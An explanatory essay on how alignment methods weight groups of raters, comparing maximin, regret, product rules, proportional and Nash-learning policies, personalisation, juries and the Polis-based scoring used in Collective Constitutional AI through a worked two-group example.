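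But a lower worst-case loss did not always mean better answers. The researchers also tried the method with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that replaces the log-loss with a squared error. In two of their simulated settings, the group-robust version of IPO reduced the highest group loss but gave the worst-served group worse answers than ordinary IPO did.

They then trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, the method reduced the highest loss among the countries and raised the lowest accuracy. The weights rose for two countries on which the model had done badly before this stage of training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had supplied the most data. The group that a model serves worst is therefore not necessarily the smallest.

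Each prompt in this experiment named the country whose opinion the model should predict, so the model could give each country a different answer and the countries did not have to compete. The researchers prove that maximin and the ordinary objective then have the same ideal policy, because every country can have its own best answer. The method's benefit was more accurate predictions for the hardest countries. The data also recorded only each country's most popular option as the preferred answer, which removed disagreement within countries. A developer who wants one policy for users who don't state their group faces a harder problem, and the experiment offers little evidence on it.

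### Which group has the lowest score?

MaxMin-RLHF compares the average scores of different groups, but Bradley–Terry scores don't support that comparison. Only the gaps between a group's scores for a prompt affect the fit to the data, so adding a constant to all of South's scores for that prompt doesn't change it. In the running example, A scores 0.85 higher than B in North and 2.20 lower in South. The table shows three ways of setting the scores' zero point and the policy that maximin produces from each, assuming $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives A and B equally often.

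| Zero point | North's scores (A, B) | South's scores (A, B) | Maximin gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B scores 0 | 0.85, 0 | −2.20, 0 | almost never |
| Average of A and B is 0 | 0.42, −0.42 | −1.10, 1.10 | 50% |
| A scores 0 | 0, −0.85 | 0, 2.20 | almost always |

In the top row, the algorithm trains for South alone because South has the lower average score under any policy that ever gives A. In the bottom row, it trains for North alone, even though each person's preferences are the same in both rows.

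Real reward models have a zero point, but it may depend on details such as how the developer initialised the network. The developer can instead choose to set each group's average score for the starting model's answers to zero, so that scores measure improvement. But then the outcome can depend on the starting model. If that model gives A 90% of the time, raising the rate hurts South and lowering it hurts North. Maximin therefore leaves the policy unchanged, even if the starting point was unfair.

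The scale of the scores is a separate problem. A large gap means that a group's picks are consistent, which can happen because its members agree or because they rate carefully, but it doesn't mean that they care more. Suppose South's raters clicked at random a fifth of the time. Their apparent preference for A would rise from 10% to 18%, and the gap would shrink from 2.20 to 1.52, even though their actual preferences hadn't changed.

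Approval partly avoids both problems, because 0% and 100% mean the same thing in every group. But it doesn't reflect how much people have at stake, and a developer can measure it only by having members of each group compare the policy's answers with specified alternatives.

### Does maximin favour the most divided group?

Mukherjee and colleagues state a lemma that would make the worst-served group easy to identify. According to the lemma, if a policy were trained for each group alone, the group whose policy had the highest entropy would always be the one with the lowest reward under maximin. Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many answers and low when it nearly always gives the same one. With $\beta = 1$ and an even starting model, North's own policy would give A 70% of the time and South's 10%. Their entropies are 0.61 and 0.33, so the lemma implies that North is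 the worst served.

The lemma can't be true for all reward functions, because subtracting 100 from every South score would leave both entropies unchanged but give South the lowest reward. The top row of the table above is another counterexample. The researchers also use the lemma to estimate how much data maximin needs, so that estimate is only as reliable as the lemma. They find that the number of comparisons required to identify the worst-served group grows with $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in entropy between that group and the next. Halving the difference would multiply that number by 16.

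A related concern is still justified, because maximin on approval gives the most weight to the group with the weakest collective preference. In the two-answer example, maximin gives South whatever weight makes A and B tie. That weight rises from one third when 10% of South prefers A to 95% when 49% does, because it takes far more weight for an almost evenly split group to balance North's clear preference.

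Under maximin, a group with no collective preference can block a change that most people in the other groups want. Suppose 70% of North and 90% of South prefer A, and a third group, East, is evenly split on every question. East's approval is 50% whatever the policy does. If the scores average zero for each pair of answers, East's score is always zero, and moving away from the starting model only adds to the penalty. The best policy is therefore the starting model itself. If that model gives A half the time, approval stays at 50% in North and South, even though always giving A would raise it to 70% and 90% and leave East's approval unchanged.

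Leximin is a partial remedy because it breaks ties by comparing results for the next-worst group. It would choose A here, but only if the developer left out the training penalty when comparing policies.

### Regret and excess loss

A better remedy is to measure each group's regret, the economists' term for how far its result falls short of the best it could have had. East's regret is always zero, so East would no longer hold back the other groups. Adding a constant to a group's scores doesn't affect its regret, because the best possible result and the actual result change by the same amount.

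Chakraborty and colleagues define such a quantity, which they call the alignment gap, but use it only in their theory. If $F_u(\pi)$ is group $u$'s average score minus the training penalty, and $\pi_u^*$ is the best policy for that group alone, the gap is

$$F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u^*\big).$$

The equality follows from the exact solution of the training objective. It means a developer could measure each group's regret by how far the shared policy is from the policy that group would have chosen for itself. Ramesh and colleagues also use a form of regret to evaluate their methods, as do Mukherjee and colleagues, although both teams train on losses and rewards.

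Regret still depends on the scale. With the scores in the running example and $\beta = 0.1$, minimising the largest regret gives A about 28% of the time. If South's raters clicked at random a fifth of the time, A's share would rise to 36%, so South would lose influence because its raters were careless. With approval in place of scores, North's regret is $0.4(1-q)$ and South's is $0.8q$. They are equal at $q = 1/3$, which yields 43% approval in North and 63% in South. South does better than under maximin because its largest possible regret is 0.8, twice North's. Dividing each group's regret by its largest possible value returns the result to an even split.

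Group Robust Preference Optimization needs a similar correction. Even a perfect model of a group's preferences has some loss, because it can't predict which individuals will disagree. The minimum loss is 0.61 for North and 0.33 for South. If the model were given each person's group and fitted both groups perfectly, North would still have the higher loss, and the algorithm would keep adding weight to North even though its loss could not fall further. Subtracting each group's minimum from its loss corrects this, because the resulting excess loss would be zero for both groups.

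The correction can overshoot when the groups have to share an answer. In the running example, minimising the largest excess loss gives a predicted preference for A of 38%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would then give A less than 1% of the time, even though 38% seems a reasonable compromise. A developer also has to estimate each group's minimum loss. A model trained on a handful of ratings can memorise them, which would make the estimated minimum too low and the group's estimated excess loss too high.

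### Compromises between the average and the minimum

In the running example, each percentage point of approval gained in South lowers approval in North by half a point, so for every additional person in South who approves, 4.5 fewer people in North do. This exchange is worthwhile under maximin until the groups have equal approval rates, but never under average approval. The table compares several rules between and beyond these two, assuming that the developer can set the share of A directly.

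| Rule | Gives A | North's approval | South's approval | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| Product, weighted by group size | 93.75% | 67.5% | 15% | 62.3% |
| At least 30% for each group | 75% | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| Maximin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Smallest maximum regret | 33.3% | 43.3% | 63.3% | 45.3% |
| Product, equal weights | 18.75% | 37.5% | 75% | 41.3% |

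The product rule multiplies the groups' approval rates together. To weight it by size, the developer raises each rate to the power of the group's population share and maximises

$$(0.3+0.4q)^{0.9}\,(0.9-0.8q)^{0.1}.$$

The rule gives more weight to gains in a group with low approval. At the best value of $q$, approval is 67.5% in North and 15% in South, so a gain for a person in South counts 4.5 times as much as one for a person in North, which equals the exchange rate. If South had less than about 6.7% of the raters, the rule would always give A and leave South at 10%. Without the size weights, the product favours South even more than maximin does.

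A minimum guarantee is easier to explain. The developer chooses the lowest acceptable approval for any group, then picks the policy with the highest average approval among those that meet it. In the running example, no guarantee above 50% is possible. A guarantee of 30% lowers overall approval by 7 points, compared with 14 for maximin. It also makes the value judgement explicit, so people can argue about the number. A guarantee based on Bradley–Terry scores would be harder to justify, since a minimum score is meaningless without a common zero.

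Ramesh and colleagues suggest mixing the two objectives by giving a weight of $1-\chi$ to the average loss and $\chi$ to the highest group loss. This limits how far the group weights can move. With $\chi = 0.5$ and an average weighted by group size, South's weight would stay between 5% and 55%.

Mixing average and minimum approval this way may change the policy abruptly. The policy always gives A when $\chi$ is below about 0.26 and gives A half the time when $\chi$ is above it. Mixing losses instead makes the change more gradual. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives A about 97% of the time at $\chi = 0.1$ and 78% at $\chi = 0.2$. The researchers leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work. Given these figures, a developer should probably check the resulting approval rates before choosing a value.

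Adaptive weights offer another compromise. In federated training, for example, each group scores the policy's answers locally and sends only the rewards to a central server. The server can then use the average, the minimum, or a weighted average that gives more weight to groups with poor results in earlier rounds. Because these weights depend on past results, training doesn't change direction suddenly whenever a different group comes last. But the server still has to compare rewards from different groups, which requires a common zero.

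Judging such a scheme by how equal the rewards are can also mislead a developer. A policy with 20% approval in both groups is equal, but both groups would prefer one with 60% approval in North and 55% in South. Maximin would also choose the second policy, because its lowest approval rate is higher. Measures of equality are therefore useful only alongside each group's results.

### Could one small or extreme group dictate the result?

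With two answers and approval as the measure, a small group under maximin can force an even split but can't impose its preferred answer, because beyond an even split the other group becomes the worst served. Exaggerating its preference doesn't help either, since the result is the same whether 10% or 0% of South prefers A. False claims of membership still work, but more than 80 supporters of A from North would have to pose as members of South before South's apparent majority changed, compared with 31 under equal group weights.

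An even split still gives a tiny group a great deal of influence. Dividing North into two groups with identical views changes nothing, which is an advantage of maximin over equal group weights. But dividing people into more groups with different views can give this influence to even smaller minorities. If every person were a separate group, a single dissenter would turn any question into an even split. Maximin therefore needs a rule about which groups count, set before anyone looks at the ratings.

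A group with extreme preferences has more influence when the developer bases regret on scores rather than approval. As South gets closer to unanimously preferring B, its score gap grows without limit, and the policy that minimises the largest regret gives A less and less often. With regret based on approval, A would still appear 29% of the time even if everyone in South preferred B.

Some extreme preferences shouldn't count at all. If South's preferred answer insulted a religious minority, maximin could still produce it half the time unless the developer had already ruled out answers that violate basic rights.

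Chance can also make a small group look badly served. Suppose there are 20 groups with 25 raters each, and true approval is 60% in all of them. Each group's estimate has a standard error of about 10 points, so the lowest of the 20 will typically be around 42%. Training for that group would be a response to sampling error, and a different group would probably come last in the next sample. With 400 raters per group, the lowest estimate would typically be about 55%. A developer can reduce the problem by setting a minimum number of raters, or by giving a group priority only when its estimated approval is below the guarantee by more than the margin of error.

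## Can a model's answers be shared out between groups?

Except for maximin, which can mix answers, the rules discussed so far weight the groups and usually select one answer. A developer can instead keep several answers. The model could give each answer in proportion to the number of people who favour it, give different users different answers, or present several views in one answer. The table compares some of these options in the running example.

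| Policy | North's approval | South's approval | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| A 64% of the time, B 36% | 55.6% | 38.8% | 53.9% |
| A for North, B for South | 70% | 90% | 72% |
| Each person's preferred answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Answers in proportion to their support

If a share $p$ of people prefer A and the model gives A that often, overall approval is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is $(1-p)(2p-1)$ lower than if the model always gave A, the more popular answer. The loss is 10.1 points in the running example and at most 12.5 points with two answers, but South's approval rises from 10% to 38.8%.

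Pooled training with $\beta = 1$ and an even start already gives this result, but developers usually set $\beta$ much lower. Proportional output also makes the effect of changing group weights more gradual. With winner-take-all output, the outcome reverses as South's weight passes one third. With proportional output, each extra percentage point of weight for South lowers A's share by 0.6 points.

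*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this with any number of answers and no group labels. It defines a group as everyone with the same favourite answer. In the running example, the groups would be the 640 people who prefer A and the 360 who prefer B, not North and South. If the raters don't match the target population, the developer still has to reweight them first.

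The simplest proportional rule is to pick a person at random and give their favourite answer, which voting theorists call a random dictatorship. But with three or more answers, pairwise comparisons don't show how many people rank each one first. Suppose half of the people rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison splits 50–50, and A is the favourite of half the people. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the rest C, A, B, every comparison still splits 50–50, but A is nobody's favourite.

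Kim and colleagues therefore work with upper limits:

1. For each answer $i$, find its worst result against any other answer, $u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j)$.
2. Treat $u_i$ as the largest possible share of people whose favourite is $i$. Those people prefer $i$ to every alternative, so their share can't exceed its support in its worst comparison.
3. Give each answer with probability $u_i / \sum_j u_j$.

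With only A and B, the limits are 0.64 and 0.36, so the model gives A 64% of the time. Adding C, the clumsy version of B that made pooled training switch to B, changes nothing, because C's limit is zero. But if the developer adds a copy of B that people like exactly as much as the original, the limits become 0.64, 0.36 and 0.36, which add up to 1.36. A's share falls to 47%, because the method counts the same 360 people twice.

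Near-copies also distort pooled scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide how to measure closeness.

### Four axioms and a control

Kim and colleagues prove that their method satisfies four axioms, or formal requirements:

- **Monotonicity:** if an answer moves up in someone's ranking, the policy doesn't give it less often.
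- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, the policy favours it.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** the policy gives each answer at least a fraction $\alpha$ as often as its share of supporters would justify, where $\alpha$ is above zero.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group that misreports its preferences can't get its favourite answer every time unless it includes everyone.

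The last two axioms are new. A random dictatorship satisfies all four but needs information that comparisons don't provide. Pooled training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model fails both new axioms.

The guarantees are fairly weak. The method ensures an $\alpha$ of at least $1/\sum_j u_j$, which is 1 in the running example but 0.74 after someone adds the copy of B. With $M$ answers, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/M$ for every population, so the limit with ten answers is 0.2. Under the general bound on manipulation, a group with 10% of the people could raise its favourite's share to 55%, although the method's limit is often much tighter in practice.

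A developer who wants to favour the majority more strongly can use a sharpness setting, written here as $\lambda$:

$$\pi(i) = \frac{u_i\, e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j u_j\, e^{\lambda u_j}}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the original method. In the running example, A's share rises to 70% at $\lambda = 1$ and 97% at $\lambda = 10$. If there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other by a majority, the policy approaches always choosing it as $\lambda$ grows. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can always choose the Condorcet winner and also satisfy their proportionality axiom.

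A test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The method's recommendation beat a randomly chosen film 59.9% of the time, compared with 77.8% for pooled training. But it gave every film a share of recommendations at least 49% as large as the film's share of fans, while pooled training never recommended some people's favourites.

The results for language models are less convincing. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on questions about favourite colours, using 1,000 simulated raters. With $\lambda = 0$, at least one colour appeared at only 9% of the rate proportional to its support, though this was better than DPO's lowest figure of zero. In a test on general instructions, GPT-4.1 made the comparisons and classified the answers. There, $\alpha$ was 0.50, compared with 0.38 for DPO, when groups preferred different styles, and 0.14, compared with 0.13, when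 they preferred different levels of expertise.

Proportional output also doesn't reflect how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues warn that a random dictatorship can satisfy a majority's weak preferences even when this harms a minority much more than it helps the majority. If the choice between A and B matters five times as much to each person in South, always giving B brings the greatest total benefit, but the proportional policy still gives A 64% of the time.

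### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another voting rule that can produce a mixture is the maximal lottery. For each pair of answers, let $M(y,y')$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ minus the share who prefer $y'$. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ such that

$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,y') \ge 0 \quad \text{for every answer } y'.$$

No alternative beats the maximal lottery on average. Suppose there are three equally large groups, and the first ranks the answers A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No answer beats both of the others, and the maximal lottery gives each answer a third of the time.

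Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies this rule to language models. It trains the policy, without using scores, to produce answers that people would prefer to those of any rival policy, typically by having it compete against earlier versions of itself. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that such methods reproduce maximal lotteries.

However, the lottery mixes answers only when there is a cycle or a tie. An answer that beats every other by even a small majority is chosen every time, which is why NLHF always gives A in the running example. *Jackpot!* treats majority rule as a reason to adopt the method. NLHF does correct one fault of pooled training, since it still chooses A after the developer adds the clumsy answer C.

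Like pooled training, NLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes the result less extreme. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and a starting model that gives each answer equally often, the trained model would give A about 80% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.01, it would almost always give A.

### Can pooled scores go against everyone?

If a reward model can give each answer any score, pooled training on complete comparisons ranks one answer above another whenever everyone prefers the first. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that this guarantee no longer holds when the score has to be a weighted sum of the answer's features.

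Their proof uses three answers with two features each: $a = (2,1)$, $b = (1,1)$ and $c = (0,0)$. Suppose 64% of people value both features equally and rank the answers $a, b, c$. The other 36% want as little as possible of the first feature and rank them $c, b, a$. Every pair splits 64–36, so the best fit places $b$'s score halfway between the other two, which requires giving the second feature no weight. Adding a near-copy of each answer barely changes the fit. If $c$'s copy is $(-0.01, 0.02)$, everyone prefers it to $c$, but it gets a lower score because almost all the weight is on the first feature.

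Pooled training also fails a requirement called pairwise majority consistency. Under this requirement, if there is a ranking where, for each pair, a majority agrees with the order, the reward model should reproduce that ranking if it can. A model trained on pooled data may not. Both results hold for a broad class of convex losses, including the usual log-loss, even if the developer has everyone's complete rankings.

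Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can fail even with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. They explain that these models have limited capacity, and that common comparisons and those between very different answers have the most influence on the fit. This suggests that a reward model could get a small group's concerns wrong even where nobody disagrees, because few comparisons involve those concerns. The paper also restores unanimity for linear reward models under idealised conditions, in which comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly.

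Thousands of raters rarely all agree, so these failures are mainly a warning about the method. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the requirement more realistic when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

Ge and colleagues offer an algorithm that satisfies both requirements. It counts how many other answers each answer beats by a majority. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer with the highest count that a linear reward model can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. They present this as theory, not as a method that outperforms current training. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a later algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than linear Bradley–Terry training. Neither algorithm helps an outvoted group, because pairwise majority consistency requires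 the reward model to rank A above B however strongly South objects.

### How far from the best average?

Even a developer who cares only about average benefit can do badly with comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the problem by a method's distortion. This is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, for the population on which it does worst. They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and that each person's picks follow their own Bradley–Terry model. If $s$ measures how consistently people pick the answer they value more, and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

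$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible answers. At $s = 5$, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The formula then gives 2.53, so no method can promise more than 39% of the best possible average, even with unlimited raters.

In the proof's example, a small minority greatly values one answer and gets nothing from the others. Everyone else gets a tiny benefit from each of the other answers. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50–50, so no method can identify the answer the minority values.

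NLHF achieves the best possible guarantee, and pooled training has a worse one. With no limit on how far the policy moves from the starting model, pooled training's distortion is at most the square of the figure above, which still guarantees 16% of the best average at $s = 5$. With such a limit, NLHF keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of pooled training can grow exponentially with $s$.

In the example behind this last result, pooled training harms the majority. Almost all comparisons involve an answer $c$, but the starting model hardly ever gives $c$, so the policy chooses mainly between $a$ and $b$. A tiny minority loves $b$, while the large majority slightly prefers $a$. Because of that minority, $b$ beats $c$ a little more often than $a$ does, and pooled training scores $b$ above $a$.

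These are worst-case results about the average, so a method with low distortion can still ignore South, as NLHF does in the running example. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off needs more information. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

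### Different answers for different users

The conflict between North and South largely disappears if the model can give them different answers. Giving answer A to North and answer B to South raises South's approval to 90% without lowering North's, and the groups' weights no longer matter for that question.

This is harder when groups overlap, because a person over 50 in South belongs to two groups but gets one answer. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten yes-or-no traits would require up to 1,024 policies, many with hardly any data. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) propose GLHF, a method that keeps one set of answer probabilities per group. For each rater, it combines the probabilities of that rater's groups, then updates them using the rater's single comparison. They prove that, with enough data, no fixed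 mixture of answers would be much more popular than the policy within any group.

The amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF, which means that group got about 93% of the benefit of its best fixed mixture instead of 78%. Choosing between four coffees is much simpler than open-ended conversation, so this result supports the principle more than its use in a chatbot.

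A model can also adapt to individuals, which would serve the 30% of North who prefer B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes one such method, PAL, which represents everyone's preferences in a shared space and can place a new user there from a few examples. Like other shared models, it works best for users who resemble those already in the data.

The first objection to adapting answers by group is that it can turn into stereotyping. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that a model may respond to a demographic label with a stereotype instead of observed preferences. They think such labels are best used to define and check a population, not to assume what its members want. In the running example, giving B to everyone in South imposes it on the 10% who prefer A.

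Guessing people's groups makes this worse. If a system guesses correctly for 80% of people in each group, approval is 62% in North and 74% in South. Overall approval is then 63.2%, slightly lower than if everyone got A. The system must guess correctly about 82% of the time to match the overall approval from giving everyone A, although South gains at much lower accuracy. Asking users what they want avoids many of these mistakes. To use one of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, a user could tell the model to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, and the model would need no other information about the user.

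Overall figures can hide such mistakes here too. In another of their examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an option. A model that swaps the two percentages still matches the overall figure of 50%.

A second objection is that giving groups separate answers may deepen divisions. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and they cite calls to limit it. The risk seems small when answers differ in tone or length, and greater when they differ on politics, where people need to understand arguments they don't already accept.

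### Choosing a jury

A developer can also choose whose judgement should decide the answer, instead of adapting it to the user. Gordon and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2022, called jury learning. The developer specifies how many jurors come from each group, a model predicts how each juror would judge, and the predictions are combined into a verdict. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) notes that several reward models can form a similar jury and vote on a language model's output.

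Choosing a jury is another way to set group weights. With nine jurors from North and one from South, the average support for A is 64%, as in pooled training. With five from each, it is 40%, as with equal group weights. With a jury, though, a developer can change the weights for each subject, depending on who has most at stake, without retraining the models that predict the jurors' views.

A jury should also reflect the disagreement within each group. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* studies how to represent many rankings with a few while keeping the original proportions. If ten rankings stand for all 1,000 people in the running example, about six should place A above B.

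But the jurors are only predictions, and the predictions for small groups are based on the least data. A related method, Modular Pluralism, combines the outputs of language models that each simulate a community, and can weight them by each community's share of the population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

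### Which decisions have to be shared?

Personalisation can't settle every disagreement. A new user has no history, and some people will refuse to reveal their group, so the developer needs a default answer for them. Group weights matter as much for that default as in ordinary pooled training. People who use a model rarely, or without an account, would get the default most often.

Refusals also have to follow shared rules when a request could endanger someone other than the user. Even if people in North are more willing to let a model help users find a stranger's home address, the stranger still needs protection from users in North. If each group set its own rule, only the views of the people making requests would count, even though others bear the risk.

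The same applies to answers that affect third parties. A landlord might use a model to summarise rental applications, and the applicants have more at stake than the landlord. If people in North ask for jokes about people in South, tailoring the answers to North's taste leaves out the people the jokes are about. For such requests, a developer could collect judgements from the people affected and weight them heavily, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey's argument about stakes suggests.

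Some tasks also allow only one outcome. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into one choice is useful when a system has to act. An AI system that schedules a meeting for people in both groups has to pick one time.

### One answer that presents several views

For many contested questions, the model can describe the main positions instead of choosing one. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate it with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton answer would cover expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions and keeping current access. A proportional model would instead give each position at a rate that matches the share of people who support it.

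Group weights can still determine which views appear. Suppose 90% of South and nobody in North holds a view, and the developer has the model include only views with at least 10% support. The model omits the view if everyone counts equally, because it has 9% support, but includes it if the groups have equal weight, because its support rises to 45%. A developer could protect small groups by including any view held by a substantial share of at least one group, provided the groups are large enough to measure.

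There is little evidence on whether this works for small groups. Only four of the works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism against people's actual views, and all four treated the population as a whole rather than examining countries or smaller groups separately. We also can't tell from the approval figures in the running example, because no rater has compared A or B with an answer that presents both. Such an answer would also be longer, and someone who wants a finished condolence letter may not want a discussion of two customs.

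### When answers should not vary

On matters of fact, a model's answers should depend on the evidence, not on how many people hold each opinion. If 36% of raters wrongly believe that two medicines are safe to take together, a proportional model would give 36% of users that wrong answer. Presenting the error as one of two reasonable views would be only slightly better. Where experts are uncertain, an answer can describe the uncertainty, but it should weight each possibility by the strength of the evidence.

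Random answers also undermine safety rules, because users can try again. If 90% of people support refusing a dangerous request, and the model therefore refuses it 90% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming each attempt is independent.

Randomness can also be unfair when people rely on consistent treatment. Two people in the same circumstances who ask whether they qualify for a benefit should get the same answer. For matters of taste, a developer can avoid contradictions by choosing an answer style at random once for each user and keeping it. This preserves the overall proportions, but a user assigned a style that doesn't suit them gets it every time unless they can change it.

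## How have public consultations on AI values weighted their participants?

Some developers have asked members of the public what rules an AI model should follow, instead of asking raters to compare its answers. The organisers of these consultations still decide how much each group counts, though they rarely state this as a weight. A group's influence depends on whom the organisers recruit, how they combine the votes and what the developer does with the result.

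### Collective Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, uses a language model to do much of the work of human raters. The model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written constitution, so one principle can influence a very large number of comparisons.

Anthropic's employees put together the constitution for its Claude models, but in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, tested what would happen if the public wrote one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the experiment.

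The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not match by race using the company's demographic tools. They used two screening questions to admit only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the last month and had read news about it in the last four months. In pilots without this screening, people had submitted confused or off-topic statements.

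The researchers screened out anyone who had not both read about generative AI and talked about it recently, which gave those people a weight of zero. They assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but far fewer had probably met both conditions. Matching the sample by age doesn't correct this, since the older people who passed the screen were probably more interested in AI than most people their age.

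Participants voted on short statements through Polis, an online platform where people can agree, disagree or pass. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then narrowed the statements to 275 by removing those that were duplicates, hateful, nonsensical or impossible for the model to follow, such as a rule that it should report illegal activity.

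### Multiplying approval across groups

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used Polis's group-aware consensus score. Polis first sorts participants into clusters that tend to vote alike. For each cluster $g$, it estimates the chance that a random member agrees with statement $s$, then multiplies these chances together:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

The formula doesn't include cluster size. The table applies the formula to North and South, treating each as a cluster. The last column shows the lower of the two groups' approval, which a similar platform called Remesh uses as its score.

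| Statement | North agrees | South agrees | Everyone | Group-aware consensus | Lowest approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive rule | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 | 20% |
| Moderately popular rule | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 | 65% |
| "Give answer A" | 70% | 10% | 64% | 0.07 | 10% |
| "Give answer B" | 30% | 90% | 36% | 0.27 | 30% |

The divisive rule has the most supporters but scores less than half as much as the moderately popular one. One more supporter in South would raise the divisive rule's score by 0.009, compared with about 0.0002 for one more in North, so a person in South counts as about 40 people in North. If the same share of each group approved of the rule, a person in South would count as nine people in North.

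Polis's group-informed consensus score is designed to let even a small group that is united against a statement stop it from ranking highly, according to *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis.

In the experiment, a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. With two clusters, a statement could reach that score with just over 85% approval in both, or with about 72% in one and unanimous approval in the other. None of the four statements in the table would qualify. About 28% of either cluster can block any rule by withholding agreement. In South, that is 28 people, or less than 3% of all participants.

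The cut-off has no special justification beyond matching Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, to keep the two constitutions comparable and reduce the risk that training would fail.

Many statements scored close to the cut-off, since the median score was 0.70. If the votes were spread evenly, each statement had about 139 votes, roughly 49 of them from the smaller cluster. A score near the cut-off would then have a standard error of about 0.05, so some of these statements were probably included or excluded by chance.

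Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) show in *The Structure of Bridging* that, for a fixed total number of supporters, the product is highest when each group supplies the same number of them. Suppose 200 people in the running example support a rule. If they make up 20% of each group, the product is 0.04. If they are 100 people from North and all 100 from South, it is 0.11, even though only 11% of North agrees. Remesh's score, by contrast, is highest when the approval rates are equal.

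### Which minorities can use the veto?

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* defines Polis's clusters as sets of participants who tend to agree with each other, so they are not demographic groups. This experiment had two clusters, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants.

A minority spread across both clusters has no veto. Suppose 10% of each cluster belongs to an ethnic minority that unanimously opposes a rule everyone else supports. The rule scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and enters the constitution. The researchers chose not to break down the votes by demographic group because of privacy risks and because they didn't want to claim to speak for particular groups, so their analysis can't show whether a minority was outvoted in this way.

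The result also depends on how the algorithm divides participants into clusters. If it put all of South and 700 people from North in one cluster, and the remaining 200 people from North in the other, 81% of the first cluster and 90% of the second would approve of the divisive rule. The rule's score would rise from 0.18 to 0.73, just above the cut-off, even though no one had changed their vote.

The clusters are also estimates based on sparse data. Participants voted on an average of 34 statements, about an eighth of the final 275. Polis replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement before sorting people into clusters, which makes people with unusual views look more typical than they are.

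*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. This objection is too simple for a minority that votes as a bloc and gets its own cluster, because such a minority can stop a rule that 83% of people support. The objection is much stronger for minorities that the algorithm doesn't put in their own cluster.

Blair and colleagues criticise both Polis and Remesh for relying on a single division into groups. They instead divide the participants once for each of the other statements, into those who approve of it and those who don't. They measure how well a rule does on both sides of each division and average the results. In their experiments, the rankings were much more stable than Polis's when votes were missing. But a division that separates South from North would be only one of many, so South would lose most of its veto.

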